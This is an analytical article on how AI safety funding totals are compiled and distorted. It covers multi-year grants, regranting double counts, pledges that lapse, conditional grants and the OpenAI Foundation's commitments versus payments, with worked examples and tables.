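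The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools donations to fill urgent gaps, publishes almost no yearly data. It says it has raised more than $30m and made more than 150 grants since September 2023. Only some of its grants go through Manifund's platform, where its account shows $1.75m in 2025 and $2.77m in the first ten months of 2026. Manifund's database, Trace, estimates the fund's giving at $15m for 2025 and $25m for 2026. Trace itemises only 9% of the fund's estimated giving and enters most of the rest as lump sums.

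The amount raised doesn't help much with dating those grants. A fund might raise $10m in December and give it away over the next two years, or raise nothing in a year when it makes many grants. Trace's estimate of $47m in total giving is also well above the "more than $30m" that AISTOF has said it has raised. Both can be right only if AISTOF's figure is out of date or a very loose minimum.

### One column, several measures

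Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* combines all these measures in a summary table, with one column for money donated in 2025 and another for money expected in 2026. Manifund explains in footnotes where most of the figures come from. These are the ten largest entries for 2026 in the November edition:

| Funder | 2025 | Source of the 2025 figure | 2026 | Source of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
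| Coefficient Giving | $409m | Awards listed by two of its funds | $1bn | The amount it plans to commit |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | No grants | $250m | Manifund's estimate from stated plans |
| Longview | $60m | Money directed | $200m | A target in hiring materials |
| Macroscopic | $30m | A page on the Effective Altruism Forum | $100m | The most it plans to give |
| Astralis | None given | None | $100m | Money it plans to "mobilize" |
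| SFF | $35m | Recommendations | $64m | Recommendations in the main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | Not yet operating | $45m | The expected size of its first round |
| AISTOF | $15m | An estimate | $40m | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | An announced programme | $20m | Manifund's estimate for unpublished awards |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | Under $10,000 in grants | $11m | Ten months of grants, scaled up to a year |

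Plans and targets from Coefficient Giving, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis make up $1.4bn, or about three-quarters of the roughly $1.85bn in the full 2026 column. SFF's $64m is the only one of the ten figures that comes from a published list of recommended grants, and some of those grants may still change.

Coefficient Giving's row uses listed awards for 2025 but planned commitments for 2026. If Manifund had used listed awards for both years, the row would have fallen from $409m to about $287m, the amount the same two funds had listed for 2026 so far. The plan is a better guide to 2026 than that figure, because the year wasn't over and some large grants weren't in the database. Still, the apparent growth from $409m to $1bn partly reflects the change of measure, and readers can't tell how much from the two columns alone.

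Astralis's entry may be for a different stage of giving. In the job posting that gave the $100m figure for 2026, Astralis also set a goal of making $100m in grants in 2027. If it already expected to grant that much in 2026, it would be planning no growth. More probably, the money it "mobilizes" in one year includes donations that it will grant in the next. Macroscopic's $100m covers more than AI safety, because it is a limit for all its focus areas, including animal welfare.

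Estimating a full-year total from the grants made so far can also mislead. BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety, had given about $9.14m in 2026 by November 1, which scales to $11m over twelve months. But BlueDot launched its largest grant programme only in May, and BlueDot's total grew by $1.18m in the 17 days before November 1. At that pace, it would finish the year at about $13.4m. That pace may not be typical either, since the largest programme's total didn't change in the two weeks before those 17 days.

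The *Bulletin* is mainly for donors, would-be grantmakers and people looking for funding, and Manifund says the figures in it are often "best guesses". A rough figure for every funder is more useful to these readers than a precise one for two or three. But anyone who adds up the columns and treats the difference between the totals as growth in grants can be misled.

### How Longview became a $350m funder

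The *Bulletin* put Longview's expected giving for 2026 at $350m in its July edition and $200m in its November edition. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that Longview's actual giving changed, because Manifund had changed its method. It got the first figure by doubling the $177m half-year rise in Longview's running total, and took the second from a target on a hiring page.

The running total left under $29m for the years before 2025, which is suspiciously small. Longview also said that its 2025 figure was more than twice the 2024 figure, which makes the $29m look even less plausible. If 2024 was anywhere near half of 2025, it would account for nearly all of the $29m, leaving almost nothing for 2018 to 2023. The $177m therefore probably includes a batch of older grants.

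Doubling the rise also doubles any error in it. If $50m of the $177m came from earlier grants, the estimate would fall by $100m, to about $250m. For the estimate to fall to $200m, about $77m would have to come from earlier grants.

Uneven giving could distort the estimate further, since Longview advises a small number of very wealthy donors. If one of them approved a $60m grant in March, the method would predict another $60m by December. Multi-year grants make this worse, because doubling a running total that included all of a three-year award would count six years of support as one year's giving.

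The $200m target in the November edition isn't inflated by old grants, as a running total can be, but it may be out of date or written to impress applicants. Manifund found no 2026 target elsewhere on Longview's website. The target could also be too low. If Longview had directed $177m by June, it needed only $23m more to reach $200m. The evidence is enough to conclude that Longview expected a much bigger year than 2025, which it also said in a later job posting, but not to calculate a growth rate.

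### When the same dollar appears in two years

Some funders in the *Bulletin* give money to others, which then make their own grants (*regranting*). If a total includes both funders, it can count the same dollar twice, and with a multi-year grant the two entries may be years apart.

Suppose that in November 2024 a foundation approves a three-year, $9m grant to a regranter that has no running costs and no other donors. The regranter gives $3m a year to research groups from 2025 to 2027.

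| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation's award to the regranter | $9m | $0 | $0 | $0 | $9m |
| The regranter's awards to research groups | $0 | $3m | $3m | $3m | $9m |
| Both added together | $9m | $3m | $3m | $3m | $18m |

Research groups receive $9m, but the combined total is $18m. A compiler who checks each year separately for duplicates won't find any, because no year contains both entries. The 2024 total is correct as a count of awards, but the totals for the next three years are wrong because money that the foundation awarded in 2024 appears in them as new giving.

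The compiler can avoid double counting by leaving out either set of awards. Counting only the foundation's award puts $9m in 2024, which is right for a study of donors' decisions. Counting only the regranter's awards puts $3m in each of the next three years, which is closer to when research groups get the money. The compiler has to make the same choice for every regranter. Making different choices would still avoid double counting, but the yearly totals would combine money dated by the foundation's award with money dated by the regranter's awards.

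Double counting is harder to estimate for real regranters because they have several donors and spend money on things other than grants. Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot a three-year, $25.6m grant for general support in 2025, and BlueDot started making grants at scale in 2026. Some of BlueDot's $11m for 2026 may therefore already be counted in Coefficient Giving's 2025 row, but BlueDot could equally have used the earlier grant for salaries and courses. That grant makes up about 36% of the $71m BlueDot has raised. If BlueDot's grants drew on each donor's money in proportion to what the donor gave, about $4m of the $11m would be counted twice. Coefficient Giving also gave BlueDot money in September 2026 to take over one of its grant programmes, so there may be some double counting within 2026 as well.

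Other overlaps fall within a single year. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it planned to give around $2m through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund projects together. That $2m is part of both the fund's $4m for 2026 and Lightcone Commons's $45m. AISTOF's grants through Manifund's platform, $2.77m so far in 2026, can also appear in the rows for both AISTOF and Manifund.

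Manifund says that such repeats shouldn't substantially change the overall picture, and that is true of these three cases. Even if all of BlueDot's grants were repeats, the overlap would be about $16m, or less than 1% of the 2026 column. It would matter more to someone studying small grants, since part of BlueDot's rise from almost nothing to $11m could be money already counted in Coefficient Giving's 2025 total.

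Larger overlaps are harder to rule out. Dustin Moskovitz is funding $29.03m of SFF's 2026 main round, and he and Cari Tuna are also Coefficient Giving's main donors. If Coefficient Giving's $1bn includes his contribution to SFF, the column counts that $29m twice. Some of Longview's $200m could also be counted twice, because any donor who follows its advice may report the same grant separately, possibly in a different year.

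## Why do multi-year grants make yearly totals jump?

Suppose a laboratory spends $10m a year, and one funder pays for all of it with three-year grants. Yearly totals that count each grant in full in the year it was awarded would show $30m in the first year, nothing in the next two, and $30m again in the fourth. Someone who saw only these totals would think the laboratory lost all its funding in the second year and won it back in the fourth, although it employed the same people throughout.

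If two more laboratories of the same size had renewals in the second and third years, the pattern would not show in the total, which would be $30m every year, the same amount the three laboratories spend. But if the funder renewed all three grants in the same year, the yearly totals would be $90m, $0, $0 and $90m.

### How far staggered renewals smooth the total

More recipients make the total smoother, but slowly. Suppose that N recipients each spend s a year, that every grant lasts k years, and that renewal dates are random and independent of one another. In any given year, a recipient has a 1/k chance of renewal, which adds ks to the total. Otherwise it adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore s, with a standard deviation of s√(k − 1). Adding up N recipients multiplies the average by N but the standard deviation only by √N, so:

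standard deviation of the total / average total = √((k − 1) / N)

With three-year grants, this ratio is 141% for one recipient, 45% for ten and 14% for a hundred. Longer grants make the total jump more. With five-year grants, the ratio for a hundred recipients is 20%.

A few very large recipients can undo most of the smoothing. The formula still works for recipients of different sizes if N is replaced by an *effective number* of recipients, which is the square of their combined yearly spending divided by the sum of the squares of their individual yearly spending. A hundred recipients that spend $1m a year each have an effective number of 100. Adding one that spends $50m a year lowers it to about 9, and the ratio for three-year grants rises from 14% to 48%. Even if the small recipients' renewals were perfectly staggered, the total would be $250m in the year the large one renewed and $100m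 in each of the next two.

Renewal dates may cluster. When a funder expands suddenly, it starts many grants in the same year, and those of the same length end together.

Open Philanthropy's grants were very unequal in size. McAleese put the median AI safety grant at about $257,000 and the mean at $1.67m, six and a half times the median. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, tested the distribution of grant sizes and found that it was far from a bell curve, though the logarithms of the sizes could well follow one. If they do, a distribution with McAleese's median and mean would have about 60% of the money in the largest 5% of grants. McAleese's figures imply roughly 200 grants in all, so the dates of about ten of them would largely determine which years had high totals.

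### Six awards to three recipients

Some of the largest early awards went to OpenAI, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI). Counted by award year, in millions of dollars, they look like this:

| Recipient | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 30.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
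| CSET | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55.0 | 0 | 46.9 |
| CHAI | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| **Total** | **5.6** | **30.0** | **0** | **55.0** | **0** | **58.9** |

The OpenAI grant, awarded in March 2017, was for $10m a year over three years. According to *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly because of a partnership that gave its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board. The full $30m was about three times what the Centre for Effective Altruism had forecast a month earlier for the whole field's spending that year. OpenAI was then working mostly on advancing AI, so a compiler could also remove the spike by ruling the grant out of scope. That would lower the 2017 total by $30m and leave the 2018 and 2019 totals unchanged, although the grant was meant to cover those years too.

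CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that studies security and emerging technologies, began with a five-year, $55m grant. The grant was unusually large partly because starting a new centre takes a long commitment, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. CSET received another $8m in January 2021 and, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, $38.92m over three years that August. Both grants added to the original while it still had years to run, so awards do not always follow a regular renewal cycle.

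The three awards add up to $101.92m. CSET described its total funding for 2019 to 2025 as more than $100m, although it put the last increase at $42m, about $3m more than the funder lists. The awards average about $14.6m a year over those seven calendar years, but no year in the table is close to that average.

CSET's first grant can also reasonably be counted in either 2018 or 2019, and the choice moves $55m between those years' totals. The award date is January 2019, but Karnofsky (2019), in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, called it the largest AI recommendation of 2018. A year later, Karnofsky (2020), in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, called it the largest of 2019 but noted that the previous review had already included it. Staff had probably recommended the grant before the end of 2018, and the formal award followed in January.

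That $55m is not evidence of a rapidly growing budget. In the review that first counted the grant, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would probably avoid major growth in its total giving for the time being. He also repeated an earlier plan to keep giving roughly level on average, with "significant year-to-year variation". These statements covered all of its causes, so spending on AI could still have grown at the expense of others.

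CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, is closer to a straightforward renewal. Its first grant was $5,555,550 over five years from August 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. The renewal came in January 2021, a few months before the five years were up, and provided $11,955,246 over another five years (Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*). Average support rose from about $1.1m to $2.4m a year, but yearly totals of awards show nothing from these grants for four years and then about $12m in 2021.

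McAleese explained that Open Philanthropy's bars in his chart vary so much because "Open Phil often makes large multi-year grants", and gave the CHAI renewal, which he put at $11m, as his example. The explanation is right, but CSET is a much stronger example. *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (tetraspace, 2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked for predictions of the funder's AI total for 2021. The forecast was $50.3m, and the answer, settled in February 2022, was $64.1m. The three CSET and CHAI awards in the table come to about 92% of that answer. If they had been made a year later, Open Philanthropy would have seemed to almost stop funding AI work in 2021.

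Gifts with no stated term can have an even larger effect. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665m, about twice the $336m that McAleese counted for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants over its whole history. He left the gift out of his chart, where it would have made every other bar look tiny even though the institute could not have spent the money that year. The institute's grants for 2025 totaled $7.08m, according to Manifund.

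### A trend line through seven totals

Grilo fitted a straight line to Open Philanthropy's yearly AI totals for 2015 to 2021, using 107 grants from its database, grouped by award year and converted to 2020 dollars. The line rose by $9.34m a year and accounted for 42% of the variation in the totals (its R²). By extending the line and adding inflation, he projected totals of $105m for 2025 and $170m for 2030.

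Grilo described the result as 90% confidence that yearly giving had grown, which overstates the evidence. His p-value of 0.114 means that if there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 11% of the time. It doesn't mean that growth was 89% likely. His standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about $3m a year to a rise of about $22m a year. That range assumes well-behaved random errors, which is doubtful when single grants dominate whole years.

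The arithmetic of the line shows how much depends on a few dates. With seven consecutive years, the slope is a weighted sum of the yearly totals:

slope = [−3·T(2015) − 2·T(2016) − T(2017) + T(2019) + 2·T(2020) + 3·T(2021)] / 28

Here T is the total for a year, and the middle year, 2018, has no weight. With only the six awards from the table, the formula gives a slope of about $6.8m a year before adjusting for inflation, or roughly 70% of Grilo's. Dating CSET's first grant to 2018, as Open Philanthropy's review did, would lower his slope by about $2m a year. If CSET's August 2021 award had come five months later, his data would have excluded it and his slope would have been about $4m a year lower, a drop of almost half.

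McAleese's chart, which includes other funders, shows an average annual increase of about $13m. If this is a simple average of the yearly changes, it depends only on the first and last years' totals, because the totals in between cancel out. One large award in the last year would then raise the apparent growth for the whole period.

Grilo's projection of $105m for 2025 was far too low. Coefficient Giving's AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI, lists 189 grants worth $324.3m for that year, about three times as much. The scope may differ, because Grilo counted an older focus area called Potential Risks from Advanced AI. But for his projection to be right, about $219m of the fund's grants would have to fall outside that area, which is hard to believe. The $324.3m also excludes $85m from a separate fund for opportunities to reduce global catastrophic risks, and some of that money may have gone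 to AI.

Multi-year awards explain only a little of the gap between the projection and the $324.3m total. The three-year grants to FAR.AI and BlueDot in 2025 were worth about $54m together. Even if the total includes both, counting only a third of each would lower it by about $36m, to 2.7 times the projection. A more likely reason for the gap is that the funder decided to expand, which no trend line through its earlier totals could have predicted.

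Forecasters who could use other information did worse than the line. When Grilo wrote, Metaculus forecasters expected $70.4m for 2025. The last estimate on the question posted by Charles (2021), *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction*, which closed in May 2025, was $75.5m. The line's poor fit is therefore a reason to doubt any single forecast for a funder that can change its plans so quickly, but not a reason to think an informed guess would have been better.

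### An 80% fall in technical grants

In October 2024, another analysis of the same database found a steep decline. Thomas Barnes's *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) sorted Open Philanthropy's AI grants into policy and non-policy work, mostly by their names, and then divided the non-policy grants by research topic. He found $28m of technical grants in 2024 so far. About 68% of this was for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do, and most of those grants came from a single call for proposals. Without evaluations, the totals were:

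| Year | Technical grants, excluding evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1m |
| 2023 | $43.4m |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8m |

The yearly total fell 82.6% from 2022 to 2024. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker agreed with most of the post but replied that 2024 wasn't comparable with earlier years, because two months of the year were left and some approved grants weren't yet on the website. The grantmaker called the $28m figure a modest underestimate.

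The unfinished year can't explain most of the fall. Barnes had already made some allowance for it, since 32% of $28m is about $9m, and scaling that from ten months to twelve gives almost exactly his projection of $10.8m. Grants approved but not yet published need a separate correction. But even if they doubled his projection to $21.6m, the total would still be 65% below 2022. Matching 2022 would take $51m on top of the original $10.8m, far more than a modest correction to the $28m would add.

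Excluding evaluations makes a larger difference. Scaling up the 2024 total to include them gives about $34m. The 2022 total with evaluations must be at least $62.1m, so the fall is still at least 46%. A shift towards evaluations may therefore explain some of the drop in the table, but not all of it.

Direct evidence also points to a real slowdown. In an online discussion, Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back this work over the previous year or two. He added that the funder had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding, and that he was building a new team. A staff shortage would reduce the number of new awards regardless of how long the grants last.

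With multi-year grants, it is also possible that awards fell but the amount of funded work did not. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every grant in the table covered three years, starting with the year of the award. The three years' awards would then support about $39m of work in 2024. Funded work would have been greater in 2022 only if comparable awards in 2020 and 2021 totaled more than $54m. That seems unlikely, since $46.9m of Open Philanthropy's $64.1m total for all AI work in 2021 went to CSET, a policy think tank. Under this assumption, funded work probably rose while awards fell by more than 80%.

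If instead all the grants covered one year, funded work would have fallen as steeply as awards. Barnes's totals don't show how long each grant lasted, so we can't use them to tell these cases apart. They are decent evidence that Open Philanthropy was approving fewer technical grants for work other than evaluations in 2024, but poor evidence that laboratories were doing less work.

### One month as large as a year

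By 2026 Coefficient Giving was growing so fast that it committed $352m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August alone, compared with $351m in all of 2025. It expects to commit at least $1bn in 2026. If the total is $1bn, August will account for about a third of it, and the other eleven months will average about $59m, a sixth of the August figure.

If the August burst of approvals had instead been due in December, a one-month paperwork delay would have moved $352m from the 2026 total to the 2027 total, with almost no effect on the recipients.

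Very large grants are also becoming more common. Coefficient Giving says that most of the grants over $20m it has made for catastrophic risks, which include biosecurity as well as AI, were made in 2026. The two-year grant to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and the three-year grant to Epoch AI together add at least $138m to the 2026 total under award-year counting, but average only about $58m a year while both are running.

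As with CHAI, some of the jump reflects a real increase in support. Epoch's renewal is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years, so Epoch's average yearly support has grown at least 2.7 times. That fits Epoch's plan to roughly triple its capacity. But this increase is much smaller than the jump from the $4.1m award to Epoch on Open Philanthropy's list to a $68m one.

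If neither organisation gets another grant in 2027, they will add nothing to that year's commitments but will still have money for the work. Redwood's grant would come up for renewal around 2028 and Epoch's around 2029. A fall in Coefficient Giving's total in 2027 could therefore reflect a gap between renewals, and a rise in 2028 or 2029 could reflect renewed support for the same work.

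## How much of the announced money is later paid?

Award-year totals count every approved grant on the assumption that it will eventually be paid. That assumption is nearly true at Coefficient Giving, which later funds over 99.5% of the grants its staff conditionally approve. But many of the largest figures in AI philanthropy are pledges, which donors have turned into grants much less reliably.

### From $25bn to $200m at the OpenAI Foundation

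The OpenAI Foundation is a useful case because figures exist for almost every stage of its giving. These figures cover all its programmes, most of which aren't about AI safety.

| Date or period | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.6m | Grants in the year |
| October 2025 | $25bn | A pledge with no timetable |
| 2025 | About $41m | Grants in the year |
| March 2026 | At least $1bn | Planned giving "over the next year" |
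| September 29, 2026 | $815m | Seven announced commitments |
| September 29, 2026 | Over $750m | Approved grant agreements |
| September 29, 2026 | Nearly $200m | Payments |
| December 4, 2026 | $1bn | Grant commitments approved in the past eight months |

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it pledged $25bn for health research and "AI resilience", the OpenAI Foundation's name for work on the risks of AI. Two months later, OpenAI still hadn't said how quickly it would grant the money, according to the Associated Press (2025). A yearly total that counted the whole pledge in 2025 would credit the Foundation with about 600 times what it gave that year.

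The two annual figures come from The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Nearly all of the $41m for 2025 came from one $40.5m batch of grants to community groups that the Foundation awarded in December. If the Foundation had awarded that batch a month later, the 2025 total would have been about $0.5m, and its giving would have appeared to fall by more than 90% from 2024.

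In March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1bn over the next year. That figure included early money towards the $25bn pledge, so adding the two would count some dollars twice. Taylor's year ran until March 2027, but The Next Web's headline said the Foundation would spend the money "this year". In June the head of the AI resilience programme, Wojciech Zaremba, again gave a figure of more than $1bn "over the next year" in *Resilience in the age of AI*. Read literally, that moves the deadline to June 2027. A compiler who enters the whole $1bn under 2026 therefore assumes that the Foundation will spend it ahead of schedule.

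TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item from December 4, reported that the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1bn in grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. TMTPost attributes both figures to the Foundation's latest tax filing, but a filing for 2025 can't cover grants made in 2026, so they probably come from somewhere else. If the figures are right, the Foundation reached its target about four months early in approvals but was still well short of it in payments. The Foundation uses approvals as its measure, according to the September report in Inside Philanthropy that Manifund cites.

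#### Why a quarter paid is not a poor record

By late September the Foundation had paid about a quarter of the money it had approved. Most of the grants were only a few months old, so this doesn't suggest it was breaking promises. A funder that pays three-year grants in equal yearly instalments, starting on approval, pays only a third of each grant in the first year.

The paid share stays low for longer when a funder's yearly commitments are growing. If a funder pays each grant in three equal yearly instalments, starting in the year of approval, and approves $200m a year for three years, it has paid $400m of the $600m, or 67%, by the end of the third year. If it instead approves $100m, then $200m, then $400m, it has paid about $367m of $700m, or 52%, even though it has made every payment on schedule.

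A fair test would follow one group of grants to the end. For example, a compiler could take the agreements the Foundation had approved by September 2026 and check in 2030 how much the Foundation had paid on them. Nobody can yet run that test on the Foundation's larger grants.

#### The part that might be AI safety

Several of the Foundation's announcements give amounts for particular programmes. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists most of them, and Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced another in September:

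| Programme | Announced amount |
|---|---|
| Economic effects of AI | $250m |
| AI resilience | Over $130m |
| Public health data | Over $125m |
| Life sciences, mainly Alzheimer's disease | $100m |
| Community groups, 2025 and 2026 | $100m |
| **Total** | **About $705m** |

AI resilience makes up about 18% of this list, and only part of it is AI safety in the usual sense. Zaremba divides the programme into four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. An equal split would give model safety about $33m, but the Foundation hasn't published the actual split.

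The OpenAI Foundation hasn't named the recipients. In June, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was "working to finalize" the $130m, and Inside Philanthropy noted that the Foundation had not yet paid it. As of November 1, Manifund could find no list of AI resilience grants. The ten latest items on the Foundation's news page include announcements of grants for community groups and health data, but none for AI resilience.

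Manifund estimates that the Foundation will give $250m to AI safety in 2026, almost twice the only amount the Foundation has announced for the programme. The estimate could still be right, since Zaremba said that more grants would follow. Manifund ranks the Foundation as the second-largest funder in the field, but a total that counts only grants with a named recipient would include $0 from it.

### Pledges that became grants

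The Foundation's smaller pledges are much easier to trace. In July 2025 OpenAI promised $50m for non-profits, and in September it opened applications to the People-First AI Fund. It awarded $40.5m to 208 organisations that December and the remaining $9.5m in June 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). It then committed another $50m and, on October 1, named 163 recipients for the full amount in the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

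Both pledges became awards in full, the first in about eleven months and the second in about four. This is good evidence that the Foundation can run an open call for $50m, but weak evidence about its $25bn pledge, which is 500 times larger and depends on what the Foundation can raise from its stake in OpenAI. EconoTimes put that stake at about $167bn at the end of 2025, including rights to more shares. The pledge is 15% of that, but Inside Philanthropy describes the holding as illiquid, so the Foundation may not be able to turn it into cash quickly.

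The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, took longer to pay out a smaller sum. It set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10m, and recipients got most of the money in 2024 and 2025. The fund changed managers because the outside organisation that ran it closed in 2025. It named its latest recipients in December 2025 and now seems to be winding down. A yearly total that counts pledges would put the full sum in 2023, while one that counts grants would put most of it in the next two years.

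Funders can also be late to decide on calls for proposals. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, closed three calls for AI safety research between May and August 2026. It planned to decide on the first two that summer, but by November 1 it had not announced any winners. If the decisions come in January, much of the $20m that Manifund expects the foundation to give in 2026 will belong in the 2027 total.

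### Promises that lapsed or collapsed

The Navigation Fund, a foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it was giving $20m a year to AI safety. Manifund says this "seems to have not materialized" and the figure has disappeared from the fund's website, and it leaves the fund out of its table. Counting the announced amount for three years would add $60m to a funding total with no known grants behind it.

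A funder may still have given money even if it announced no grants. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund announced its launch in 2023 and then posted no grants or updates on its website, so it also looked inactive. In 2026 it appeared as a donor of about $2m to the first round of Lightcone Commons. The Navigation Fund's $20m a year is best treated as unconfirmed and left out of totals until somebody finds the grants.

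The FTX Future Fund is the most serious failure. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and its executives financed the fund, which opened in February 2022 and supported AI safety among other causes. By the end of June it had reported about $132m in grants and investments. Its staff resigned on November 10, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

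Some recipients had to give back money they had already received, so even payments, normally the safest figure to count, were not final in this case. Two charities called Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruist projects, later agreed to return about $26.8m to the bankrupt FTX, equal to everything they had received from the company and its foundation in 2022.

Suppose a fund awards a laboratory $10m, pays $4m and goes bankrupt, and the laboratory later returns $1m. The laboratory keeps $3m of the $10m award. If another donor then gives $6m to save the project, a list of awards shows $16m for work that received $9m. This could have happened after FTX's collapse, because Open Philanthropy invited applications from recipients who had lost their funding.

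A record of awards should keep the Future Fund's grants in 2022, while a record of payments should include only the money that arrived and list any money later returned on a separate line. Subtracting money returned in 2024 from that year's total would make new giving look smaller than it was.

### Recommendations that change after publication

On September 30, 2026, SFF published $64.58m in recommendations from its main round. Two weeks later, that total had fallen to $63.13m, and the amount SFF expected to distribute had fallen from $65.08m to $63.64m. Both changes are about 2%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in a yearly total, but they happened within two weeks, and SFF warns that more details may change.

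One withdrawal accounts for at least part of the fall. On October 3, SFF withdrew its recommendation to fund the researcher John Wentworth because it objected to some of his public statements. It had already paid him a Speculation Grant and said only that its funders would not pay the rest, but he no longer appears in the published recommendations. Totals compiled from the current list may therefore omit the Speculation Grant, and totals compiled from the first version will include money he will never receive.

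The head of the organisation that runs SFF's process said it had not gone ahead with some applications that SFF's evaluators had recommended. These applications dropped out before SFF published its first total, so comparing the two published versions understates how much changes between an evaluator's recommendation and a payment.

Funders can also give far more than they planned. SFF had estimated $14m to $28m for this round, so the revised total is still more than double the top of the range. Its Freedom Track, one of three tracks with separate evaluators, exceeded its estimate the most, receiving $31.22m against an expected $2m to $4m. Lightcone Commons originally expected a first round of $15m to $25m and now expects about $45m. A compiler who reduced every planned figure, assuming donors fall short, would have made both estimates less accurate.

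### The $52m that Resolution may not receive

Coefficient Giving's $160m grant to Resolution consists of a $108m base and up to $52m more. According to Resolution, the additional money depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Under US accounting rules for conditional gifts, a recipient would generally record only the base at the start. The announced total is 48% larger than the base.

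Compilers can count the base in full and multiply the conditional part by the share they expect the funder to pay, *p*:

expected total = $108m + *p* × $52m

| Expected share of the conditional part | Expected total | Share of the headline |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $108m | 67.5% |
| 50% | $134m | 84% |
| 100% | $160m | 100% |

The $134m is an average over possible outcomes. If the $52m is all or nothing, Resolution will receive either $108m or $160m. For this grant, the range is more informative than the average. The average works better in a total of many conditional grants, because some recipients will meet their conditions while others won't.

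The expected total also depends on the wording of the condition. Suppose the condition requires Resolution both to hire enough people and to need enough computing, and each has a 70% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of meeting both is 49%, and the expected total is about $133m. But a larger team will probably need more computing, so the two are likely to be met together. If they always are, the chance is 70% and the expected total is about $144m. Resolution hasn't published the exact terms, so an outsider can't choose between these figures.

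An estimate above 50% has some support, because Resolution says it is growing rapidly, pays well above the norm for non-profits and expects to need still more people and computing later. But it is competing for researchers with AI companies that offer shares it can't match. An estimate of 60% to 80% seems reasonable and gives an expected total of $139m to $150m, though it is based on judgement and not on the outcomes of similar grants.

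Coefficient Giving could end up paying less than $160m without anything having gone wrong. Resolution might need less computing than it expected, and the funder could give the money to someone else. With SFF's matching pledges, by contrast, a recipient loses money if other donors don't give enough.

Even if Resolution meets every condition, some of the $52m in conditional funding may belong in a later year than the $108m base. A compiler who counts commitments when they become firm would put $108m in 2026 and add the rest when Resolution qualifies for it. Compilers could easily overlook this choice because the grant was still missing from Coefficient Giving's public database in November, and anyone adding it by hand would probably copy the $160m from the announcement.

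### Long pledges and gifts of computing

Jan Beckers pledged €50m over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund, which opened on September 14, 2026. Manifund lists about $10m for the fund in 2026, close to a full year's share of the pledge, but the fund had only three and a half months of the year left. At a steady pace, it would give between about €2m and €5m of the pledge by the end of December. The foundation behind the fund has made grants since 2023, so the foundation's total for 2026 could be higher.

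In October 2026 the chip company NVIDIA committed to provide computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which would be $50 million a year if split evenly. NVIDIA can meet this commitment without paying cash, so the closest equivalent to a payment is the computing that researchers actually use.

The value also depends on which prices a compiler uses. Suppose NVIDIA provides the same amount of computing each year, worth $50m at today's prices, and the market price falls by 20% a year. The last year's share would be worth about $20m, and the whole gift about $168m. If shortages push prices up instead, the gift could be worth more than $250m. Manifund leaves it out of its table, which is sensible for a total of grants. A compiler measuring the resources available to researchers should include it, preferably in hours of computing.

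### Separate columns and explicit probabilities

Keeping each stage in its own column prevents most of these mistakes. A compiler can record how much a funder has announced, approved without conditions, approved with conditions, and paid. Each entry needs a date because money moves between columns, and the same money shouldn't appear in two columns at once. When a funder pays $4m of a $12m award, the compiler should move $4m to the paid column and leave $8m as approved but unpaid.

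Anyone who needs a single number can then give each column a weight. The OpenAI Foundation's figures from September show how, assuming that the approved agreements were all part of the announced commitments. The weights are only for illustration:

| Stage on September 29, 2026 | Amount | Weight | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | $200m | 100% | $200m |
| Approved but unpaid | $550m | 99% | $545m |
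| Announced but not approved | $65m | 50% | $33m |
| **Total** | **$815m** | | **About $777m** |

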